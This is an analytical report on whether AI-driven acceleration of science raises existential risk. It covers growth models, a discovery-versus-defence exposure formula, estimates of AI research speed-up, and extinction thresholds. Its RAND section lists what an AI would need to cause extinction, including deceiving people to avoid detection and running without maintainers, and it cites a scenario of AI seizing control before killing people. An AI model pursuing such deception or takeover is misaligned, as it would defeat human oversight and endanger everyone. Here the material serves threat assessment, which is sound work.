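If technology eventually makes the world safe enough, faster progress reduces the number of dangerous years before then. If it never does, a catastrophe will eventually happen, and faster progress can't make it more likely. Halting progress doesn't remove the risk, because even a small hazard rate makes catastrophe nearly certain over time if the rate never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The hazard rate might then be much lower than today, but people would have to live through the nuclear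 standoffs of the twentieth century again, and with enough repeats one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

None of this explains why technology should ever make the world safe. They acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism that people mostly assert this hope without defending it strongly. They respond with a second model, in which a planner divides society's resources between consumption and safety. New technology raises the hazard rate and spending on safety lowers it. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner spends a growing share of resources on safety. The hazard rate first rises and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economic theory that some harms of growth worsen in poor countries and ease as those countries become rich. According to *The Returns to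 Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with the data.

The result requires two conditions. First, it must be possible to lower the hazard rate by spending all the gains from new technology on safety. Second, when a person's consumption doubles, the value to them of an extra pound must fall by more than half. If either condition fails, the planner never spends enough on safety, and a catastrophe is certain in the long run.

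In the simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe permanently. Some of the inputs were chosen to make the graph clear, so the 65% isn't a forecast. If technology jumped ten years ahead overnight, humanity would skip ten years of danger, and that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

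Over a short horizon, the same jump increases the risk. With their figures, it raises the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten calendar years from 1.1% to 1.3%, because people reach the more dangerous levels of technology earlier. According to the summary of an earlier draft, reproduced in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, faster growth "initially increases risk" but improves the chance of survival in the long run. Someone estimating the risk to 2040 could therefore accept the whole model and still consider acceleration dangerous.

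Their answer for transition risk is less definite. Without a planner, the answer depends on how sharply the hazard rises with speed, as in the table above. A planner who responds to the danger makes it easier for acceleration to reduce risk, partly because one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. For example, testing waste water for new diseases guards against accidents at every laboratory in the area. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model exaggerates the savings from running risky experiments at the same time.

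A later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". *Strategy* (2PM, 2026), a business blog post about that version, goes further and argues that people should outrun risk rather than wait for it to pass. But a passage it quotes from the paper allows for a limit. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, the safest growth rate can be finite, and AI could push progress beyond it.

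For AI, the most important assumption in the basic model is that everything affecting the hazard rate speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. The hazard rate is A × x, where A is the level of technology, which raises the hazard, and x falls as protective policies improve. However fast technology grows, x = 1/(1 + t)² at time t. If technology grows slowly, say as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is e⁻², or about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5 with the same policies, the cumulative hazard has no upper limit and the chance of survival is zero.

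Trammell and Aschenbrenner's more optimistic results also assume that the planner makes the best choices given its own preferences, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that real policy falls far short of this. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they become, in which case wealth would do little to reduce the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the possibility that powerful AI's values might become fixed before anyone realises that rising consumption adds to the risk, so that nobody takes precautions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that slowing technology down reduces the total risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. A tenfold acceleration in research with no acceleration in lawmaking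 might meet this seemingly demanding condition.

### When defence falls behind discovery

The following illustration is the report's own, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that at ordinary speed people can foresee a dangerous technology L years before it arrives, and that they start work at once on a defence that takes D years. AI speeds up discovery by a factor of g and defence by a factor of d. The warning time shrinks to L/g and the time needed for the defence shrinks to D/d. People are exposed for the difference:

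exposure = the larger of zero and D/d − L/g

Let L be 10 years and D be 8, so the defence would normally be ready with two years to spare. Suppose also that there are ten such technologies, each with a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in every year that people are exposed to it.

| Case | Warning time | Time to build defence | Exposure to each technology | Total risk from all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
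| Ordinary speed | 10 years | 8 years | 0 | 0 |
| g = 10, d = 1 | 1 year | 8 years | 7 years | 6.8% |
| g = 10, d = 5 | 1 year | 1.6 years | 0.6 years | 0.6% |
| g = 10, d = 10 | 1 year | 0.8 years | 0 | 0 |

When discovery alone speeds up, each technology brings seven exposed years, which makes seventy in all, and 1 − 0.999⁷⁰ is about 6.8%.

With these numbers, discovery can run up to 1.25 times as fast as usual before any exposure appears, even if defence doesn't speed up at all. A technology that sped up research by a fifth would reduce this margin but do no harm. This answers the objection that the argument counts against everything that speeds up research. If discovery runs at ten times its usual speed, defence has to run at least eight times as fast as usual to prevent exposure.

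The speed of defence also matters more than the exact speed of discovery. If defence stayed at the same speed, people would be exposed for 7 years with discovery ten times as fast, and for 7.9 years with discovery a hundred times as fast. Two people who disagree about whether AI will speed up science tenfold or a hundredfold could therefore reach almost the same estimate if they agree that defences won't speed up.

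AI would speed up some defensive work, as AI Impacts objects, but defending people usually involves more than research. If three of the eight years are laboratory work, and the other five go on passing laws, building factories and vaccinating people, making the laboratory work ten times faster cuts the total only to 5.3 years. People would be exposed for 4.3 years, and the total risk would be 4.2%. Nielsen likewise writes that defences often depend on coordination across society, which moves at the speed of institutions. But AI Impacts notes that the pace at which people can take part in decisions isn't fixed, and that AI will probably speed that up too. A legislature that used good AI advisers might need one year where it used to need four, though whether it would use them depends on politics, which the formula doesn't cover.

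Wider access also raises the risk in each exposed year. If AI gave so many people access to the ten technologies that the annual chance of extinction from each tripled to 0.3%, the risk in the second row of the table would rise from 6.8% to 19%.

If nobody sees a danger coming, however, L is zero and the speed of discovery no longer affects the result, so people are exposed for eight years whether or not AI speeds up discovery. Faster discovery would bring such dangers sooner, which matters over a short horizon, but it would not lengthen the exposure to any of them, and faster defence would shorten it.

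The formula is also consistent with Trammell and Aschenbrenner where their assumptions hold. If the defence takes 12 years instead of 8, people are exposed for two years even at ordinary speed. Speeding up everything tenfold cuts that to about ten weeks, whereas the harm in the table comes from uneven acceleration.

The illustration is probably too optimistic. It assumes that people start working on a defence as soon as they foresee the danger, but governments often wait for a disaster first. It also assumes that a defence is possible. If none is, as with the worst of Nielsen's recipes for ruin, the exposure never ends, and slower discovery can only delay its start.

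### Differential technological development

The remedy that fits this model is *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones while leaving the rest of science alone. Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower the risk from pandemics more than speeding or slowing all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* makes a similar case for working on goals other than accelerating science, and suggests that several years of this work could be quite valuable if transformative AI might arrive soon.

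If discovery runs at ten times its usual speed and defence gains nothing, the exposure is seven years. Halving the speed of discovery cuts this to six years, while doubling the speed of defence cuts it to three. Governments could in principle remove the exposure by slowing discovery alone, but only by giving up nearly the whole acceleration. This is only one set of numbers, but it suggests that someone with limited influence should usually try to speed up defence before trying to slow discovery.

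Markets won't necessarily supply that defence. Nielsen notes that they made flying much safer, cutting deaths per passenger roughly fiftyfold in fifty years, because a crash is visible and costs the airline money. They did much worse with asbestos and carbon emissions, where the harm took decades to appear or fell on other people. He expects many of the dangers from superintelligent AI to resemble these. Some of the defences he mentions would have to protect everyone, such as buildings as secure as high-containment laboratories, or wearable devices that detect a germ and adjust the wearer's immune response. He calls both ideas speculative. He also thinks surveillance is often important for keeping people safe, which is a problem because whoever does the watching gains power over everyone else.

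Research on defence can also speed up discovery, because people preparing for an engineered virus have to work out what it might look like. But if a programme doubled the speed of both, from ten to twenty for discovery and from one to two for defence, each period of exposure would still fall from 7 years to 3.5. The greater danger is that more people would learn how to build the weapon from the programme's published results. If this more than doubled the danger in each exposed year, the programme would do more harm than good.

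## Measuring how much AI speeds science and technology

The tenfold acceleration in the examples above was an assumption. Two well-known forecasts also use tenfold as their headline figure, but it doesn't come from measurements of how fast science moves. Technological progress has no natural unit, so economists usually infer it from *total factor productivity*, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. That works for whole economies over decades, but it is slow to show AI's recent effect on a single field such as biology. Estimating the speed-up therefore requires combining a model with indirect evidence from particular fields.

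### A century in a decade

The most explicit calculation is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), where the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse ask what it would take to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. To illustrate this pace, they imagine the history of 1925 to 2025 running ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

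The calculation starts with research effort, meaning the amount of thinking that goes into research. Human effort grows by about 4% a year, and AI effort grows much faster. The computing power that companies use to train leading models has been rising about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of it about three times as effective, so effective training compute rises more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls at roughly the same pace. The computing power available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these two trends could make the population of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year (10 × 2.5).

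MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, because AI effort grows by 2,400% while human effort grows by 4%. This compares growth rates, so it doesn't mean that AI does 600 times as much research. While AI's share of research thinking is small, its growth barely affects the total. The acceleration begins around parity, when AI contributes as much research thinking as people do, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades.

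More thinking doesn't bring proportionally more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this with a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so a hundred times the effort gives only about thirty times the speed. The exponent β, which they set at 2.4, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones. With effort growing at 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year, so a year-equivalent here is a 1.25% improvement in technology.

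Making progress ten times as fast immediately would take about 21.5 times as much effort, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10. Keeping that pace as ideas got harder to find would then require effort to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. After ten years, effort would be about 620 times its original level (21.5 × 1.4¹⁰).

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than that. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing at parity and AI never speeds up its own improvement, yet effort still rises fivefold a year. In their aggressive scenario it rises 25-fold. Solving their equation for steady growth over ten years gives these results:

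| Yearly growth in research effort | Total increase over ten years | Progress in year-equivalents | Average speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (people only) | 1.5-fold | 10 | 1 |
| Doubling | 1,000-fold | about 80 | 8 |
| Fivefold (conservative) | 10 million-fold | about 280 | 28 |
| 25-fold (aggressive) | 100 trillion-fold | about 660 | 66 |

Their own figures are slightly higher, at about a century for yearly doubling and over three hundred years for the conservative scenario, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. The aggressive scenario ends with ten million times as much effort as the conservative one, but only 2.4 times as much progress. People who disagree enormously about how fast AI will grow could therefore still get fairly similar factors, provided they agree that thinking is what limits research.

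Because progress also depends on experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a century of progress in a decade would need a 10,000-fold increase in research effort, ten times what the equation suggests. Their table puts conservative growth in effort at ten million-fold, though one passage gives ten billion-fold. Even the smaller figure is a thousand times what they need. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade, "or far more", is more likely than not if companies keep scaling AI. Their central estimate of the speedup would therefore be more than tenfold.

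Amodei reached his factor of ten without a growth equation. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he predicted a "compressed 21st century", in which AI lets biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. Those ranges allow factors from five to twenty. He argued that a small number of discoveries, such as new ways to edit or read genes, drive much of the progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could make them perhaps ten times as often. His number allows for limits on how much intelligence can speed up research, including the time cells take to grow, the scarcity of data, and the law. The estimate is the judgement of someone who has a doctorate in biophysics but also runs a company that sells AI, so it adds modest support to the calculation.

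### Experiments, factories and regulation

Suppose a project takes ten years, with five spent on thinking and five on growing cells, building equipment and running trials. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the project would still take five years, a speed-up factor of two. In general, if AI doesn't shorten a share p of the original time, the factor can't exceed 1/p. A factor of ten therefore requires AI to speed up work that takes at least 90% of the original time, even if that work then takes no time at all.

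Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, argued that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy rather than from research. They think research contributes less to growth than people assume. They also argue that it involves much more than abstract reasoning, so an AI that could do a researcher's whole job could also do many other jobs. They aren't sceptical about AI's eventual effects, but their argument implies that AI which only thinks would speed up science modestly, and that a large acceleration would come later, alongside AI that can also do much of the physical work.

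*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, emphasises what happens after AI methods are invented. Developers must turn the methods into useful products, and adoption then depends on how fast people, organisations and laws can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy on a similar timescale, with safety rules slowing adoption most where mistakes are dangerous.

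Slow adoption is a good reason to expect slow economic growth, but a weaker reason to expect dangerous technologies to arrive slowly. Building a mirror bacterium doesn't require any factory or hospital to adopt anything, whereas most defences protect people only once they are widely used. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow, the technology route would therefore be more dangerous than a single economy-wide factor suggests.

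MacAskill and Moorhouse give three replies to the argument that bottlenecks would limit progress. First, overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could produce a century's worth of progress even if particle physics made none. Second, AI could make better use of scarce equipment by spending the equivalent of millions of years of human labour choosing which experiment to run. Third, simulations could replace experiments in some fields, and robots could eventually run the remaining experiments.

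The reply about averages doesn't help someone estimating extinction risk, since a century of progress in mathematics does little to bring mirror bacteria closer. The reply about better experiments is more convincing. A well-chosen experiment can make ten others unnecessary, so the untouched share p isn't fixed. Laboratories can also run experiments side by side. A hundred times as many ten-year trials would produce a hundred times as many results a year, though only after the first ten years. But running experiments in parallel can't shorten a chain in which each experiment depends on the last.

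Extra research effort speeds up technology less if researchers first do the work that can be split up and eventually have to wait for results. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which credits this point to Trammell, models it by replacing the main equation with one in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten million-fold increase in effort then raises the growth rate of technology from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, or about 13-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that "the case no longer seems clear" under this equation, especially if ideas also get harder to find.

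That 13-fold rate also applies only at the end of the decade, when effort peaks. If effort grows steadily, the average factor over the ten years is about 7, or about 3.5 if ideas get harder to find at the rate in the main equation. The same growth in AI therefore gives a factor of 28 or 3.5, depending on whether researchers can divide their work without limit.

### Mathematics since October 2026

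AI should speed up mathematics more than almost any other field, because mathematicians need no laboratory and a computer can check a proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, mostly the work of an unreleased model. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

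About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's math papers came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification (Fakti, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

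Specialists have examined a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis most closely. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and the locations of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker version that excludes zeros from part of the region where they might lie. By 19 October, the specialists who had reviewed the proof generally agreed that it was correct, according to Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026). Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the proof used techniques that human mathematicians had developed.

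A month later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, which he had produced with the company's model, Claude. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, almost all of OpenAI's results came from a simple prompt, whereas Alpöge's expertise played a major part in repeated attempts to get closer to a proof. Within a day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written checker found no errors.

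This result is overwhelming evidence that AI can now do research mathematics at the highest level, but how many years it saved is harder to estimate. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking his draft. If it holds, AI brought the theorem forward by perhaps a year. If it fails, the gain could be very large, since the problem had been open for more than 160 years.

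We can't calculate a speedup factor from OpenAI's 372 groups of results either, unless we know how many problems of similar difficulty mathematicians would have solved in the same period. Several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions. If so, the count includes answers that nobody was looking for.

Understanding has also sped up far less than proof. The Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof, as International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation, written with the help of three AI systems, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Checking was an even bigger burden in the first round of First Proof, an earlier test of AI on research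 problems. The mathematician Daniel Litt says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models together solved "maybe eight" problems and produced thousands of pages of garbage. Lean removes much of that burden where a formal proof exists, but biology has no equivalent.

### Anthropic's enzyme search

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had led the discovery of a new enzyme system in the genes of viruses. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 AI agents picked out 3,500 candidates, which Anthropic narrowed to the 20 most compelling. One agent found an unusual repeating pattern of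 DNA beside the gene for one of the enzymes. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They hadn't published, but for three years they had regularly used Anthropic's models for coding and drafting, which involved sharing key findings. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he raises the possibility that Anthropic trained later models on that information. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts, that its biologists can't see them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system.

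The case is poor evidence that AI brought the discovery forward by years. Claude may have learned from the Copenhagen team's work, in which case the search shows little about what AI can find by itself. Even if it hadn't, the search was fast but found something that at least the Copenhagen team already knew. AI may still have sped up the discovery, because the Copenhagen team was also using Claude and might have taken longer without it.

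The search was also only one step in the research. Anthropic's researchers haven't established what the sequences do, and Aaron Engelhart, a molecular biologist at the University of Minnesota, says the results don't demonstrate gene editing. Finishing a two-month search in a day speeds up that step about sixtyfold. But if the search is part of a four-year project, the whole project shrinks from 48 months to about 46, a speed-up factor of 1.04.

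AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a larger example of AI speeding up one task much more than it speeds up medicine as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AlphaFold produced in one year what experimental methods would have needed 80 years to produce, though they note that experiments reveal details its predictions leave out.

Figures for how widely scientists use AI don't measure how much it speeds up their research. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that AI-related publications in the natural sciences rose by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000. That rise could reflect faster discovery, more papers per discovery, or a fashion for mentioning AI. Jedlička also describes laboratories in which AI controls robots that carry out experiments. These are more relevant here because they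 could speed up experiments, which thinking alone cannot do.

### Coding activity and software releases

Software is a useful test because programmers don't have to wait for cells to grow and face little regulation. According to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

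The gap suggests that most of the extra work never became a finished product. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and fix it, and these tasks may not have sped up as much as writing code. However, the 180% is the top of a range, and a count of releases would miss any improvement in their contents. Downloads are a poor guide to the technology route, because a dangerous tool can do harm with only one user. But a tool has to work before anyone can misuse it, so the rise in releases is probably a better guide than the rise in coding.

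The evidence from mathematics and software could therefore be consistent. AI is strongest at tasks that a computer can check, which describes almost all of a proof but only part of a finished program. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields. If so, the Riemann proof should change forecasts for biology much less than those for mathematics.

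### A low, middle and high factor

The speed-up factor for experimental science matters most for the technology route, because the dangerous technologies people worry about most are biological. The values below are averages over the first ten years after AI can do most of the thinking in research. They are judgements, and a reasonable person could change any of them by half. The third column gives the largest share of research time that AI could fail to shorten and still achieve each factor.

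| Estimate | Speed-up factor | Untouched share | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5 | 67% | Software releases start to grow as fast as coding activity | Releases stay about 30% up while models keep improving |
| Middle | 5 | 20% | Robotic laboratories, or simulations that hold up when tested, multiply the number of confirmed results a year | AI proposes candidates faster than laboratories can test them, and the backlog grows |
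| High | 25 | 4% | New drugs or materials go from idea to working product in months, in several fields | Research effort only doubles each year after parity, or long chains of experiments still take years |

The low factor is close to what Demirer, Musolff and Yang found for software, with a little added because today's AI still does only part of the thinking. The middle factor lies between 3.5 and 7, the results of assuming that researchers must increasingly wait for experiments. The high factor is near the 28 in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario and a little above the top of Amodei's range, so it is plausible only if almost nothing in the laboratory delays research. The middle factor deserves the most weight, because the high one leaves out a limit that its proponents accept, and the low one assumes that laboratories would hardly reorganise to use an enormous supply of AI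 thinking.

For the years before AI can do most research thinking, a factor between 1 and 1.3 fits the evidence from software and biology better than any of these. Mathematics needs a separate, higher figure. The estimate for biology would change most if a discovery like Anthropic's enzyme system went from a pattern in a database to a demonstrated function in weeks, and records showed that no other team had already done the work.

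## Judging whether a new technology could kill everyone

The risk from the technology route depends partly on the chance that nobody survives once someone uses or releases a dangerous technology. Forecasters can easily overestimate that chance by imagining a terrible disaster and assuming that it would leave no survivors. Most technologies that could kill billions of people could not kill everyone.

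### The gap between catastrophe and extinction

In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the research, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh calls total extinction "a very high bar". A disaster would have to kill almost everyone in every environment where people live, and leave the rest unable to feed themselves or have children. It would have to do so before people learned enough to respond. The worst epidemics in history fell far short. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. By one estimate, diseases that European colonists carried to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population.

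In research for the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez asked what would happen to the survivors if civilisation collapsed. She considered three disasters and judged how likely each was to lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Immediate deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
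| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000, which would require at least 99.999% of people to die. As few as 100 to 1,000 people might carry enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth.

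Rodriguez's reasoning relies heavily on stockpiles. She expects leftover food and supplies to keep a shrinking number of survivors alive for between one and ten years, long enough to learn to farm and fish. One to two billion people are already subsistence farmers. Many of the others could still die because they don't know how to get food. More than a hundred men of the Franklin Expedition died in the Arctic, where Inuit had lived for millennia, because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez calls her work a first step, and she spent only five to ten hours on one part of it, so the thresholds are rough.

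Rodriguez also points out that survivors would live in scattered groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance that all die out is 45%, though she doubts that such large groups would be so likely to die out.

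These results depend heavily on independence, as she acknowledges. Let c be the chance that one shared cause kills every group, and let q be the chance that any one of the n groups otherwise dies out for reasons of its own:

chance of extinction = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

With 800 groups and a q of 99%, the chance of extinction is 0.03% if c is zero and 20% if c is 20%. When there are many groups, almost all of the risk comes from the shared cause. To judge whether a technology could cause extinction, it is therefore better to ask whether it could reach people who had cut themselves off, or stop them from recovering after their supplies ran out. The number of people it could kill in its first month is a poor guide. A sealed shelter with a year's food would protect its occupants from a disease that died out within months, but not from a change to the soil or climate that lasted for decades. Some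 people might be immune to a new disease, but immunity wouldn't save them if their crops failed too.

### RAND's three cases

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They looked for scenarios that would disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors.

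RAND considered a case in which an AI fired all of the world's nuclear warheads, about 12,000. Even if it aimed for the places that would burn most, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. RAND found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Scientists still disagree about how bad a nuclear winter would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, and another team's prediction of much less soot. Even under the higher estimate, about 3 billion people would survive.

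RAND's nuclear result applies to existing arsenals. The world had over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and AI could make it cheaper to build that many again or to invent something worse. A commenter in the forum thread *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* estimates a chance well below 0.1% that nuclear weapons alone directly cause extinction by 2100. The commenter worries more about a future war that combines them with biological weapons and swarms of drones that hunt survivors in bunkers.

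It is less clear whether pathogens could kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. Vermeer writes that designers could probably achieve nearly 100% lethality with a combination of pathogens, and that the main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves. The report's conclusion, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, is more cautious. The researchers couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out. That uncertainty should widen a forecaster's range of estimates in both directions.

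Deliberate climate alteration came closest to disproving RAND's hypothesis. RAND thought ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because some people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a quantity smaller than the mass of plastic made each year could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", although the researchers weren't sure how AI would help to bring it about. Whoever did it would need to run an enormous chemical industry for years without other countries noticing or stopping them.

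RAND concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction:

- It would need to have extinction as an objective.
- It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
- It would need to persuade or deceive people for long enough to get their help and avoid detection.
- It would need to keep operating without human maintainers, because it would still have to deal with the survivors after society collapsed.

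An AI that killed everyone for its own ends would not count towards the technology route, but the physical obstacles would be much the same for people. People would also have more trouble with the last requirement, because attackers who released a plague would have to survive it in order to hunt down everyone else. Few people want extinction either. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that stockpiled nerve agent, hoped to spare its own several thousand members, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh. (If it had succeeded, so few people would have been left that, by Rodriguez's guess, they might well have died out anyway.)

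RAND found extinction implausible in all three cases unless somebody deliberately sought it. If that is right, laboratory accidents and most wars add little to extinction risk through these three means, however many people they kill. This conclusion is somewhat weaker if one disaster follows another. RAND warned, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, including a natural one.

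The campaign group Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligent AI needn't limit itself to three methods, and that it could take control first and kill people later. In 1940 the Netherlands, with 9 million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. An AI that had gained control could kill the remaining people over any length of time. This possibility is a good reason not to use RAND's results as an estimate for the self-improvement route. It matters much less for the technology route, where people using a weapon would usually have no reason to keep killing after they had won.

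### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria may be an exception to RAND's finding about intent, because they could spread and kill without anyone directing them. The molecules of life have a handedness, as gloves do. In every known organism, DNA is right-handed and the amino acids in proteins are left-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, argued in *Science* that nobody should build one (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*).

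They argue that because living things recognise one another's molecules partly by shape, a mirror bacterium could get past many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. It would probably also resist the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. A 300-page technical report accompanied the article. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, summarises the report's claims that mirror organisms could spread quickly across the world, infect people fatally, and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction.

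This danger comes closer to the shared cause in the formula above than any other that scientists have foreseen. A self-sustaining organism could reach isolated communities without anyone sending it there. It could still be in the soil when their stored food ran out, and it might also kill their crops. It wouldn't need an objective or human maintainers, so a laboratory that released it through carelessness could do as much harm as one that meant to kill people.

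Even if a mirror bacterium escaped, extinction wouldn't be certain. The same mismatch that protects it from predators would make much ordinary food useless to it, so it might grow slowly or not at all outside a laboratory. Some immune defences might still work against it. People might also survive in sealed buildings with filtered air, and find drugs that treat the infection or crops that resist it. Nobody can safely settle these questions by releasing one. A forecaster could defend a 5% or 50% chance that a worldwide spread would kill everyone, but not a figure near zero.

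The scientists' reaction is fairly encouraging. Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* notes that some who signed the warning had spent years working towards the technology. *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) describes plans for meetings in 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in France, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore, where researchers would examine the findings and discuss prevention. Stanford University's *Potential risks of mirror life* (2024) stresses that whole mirror organisms weren't imminent. Mirror bacteria were still hypothetical when Amodei wrote about them in January 2026.

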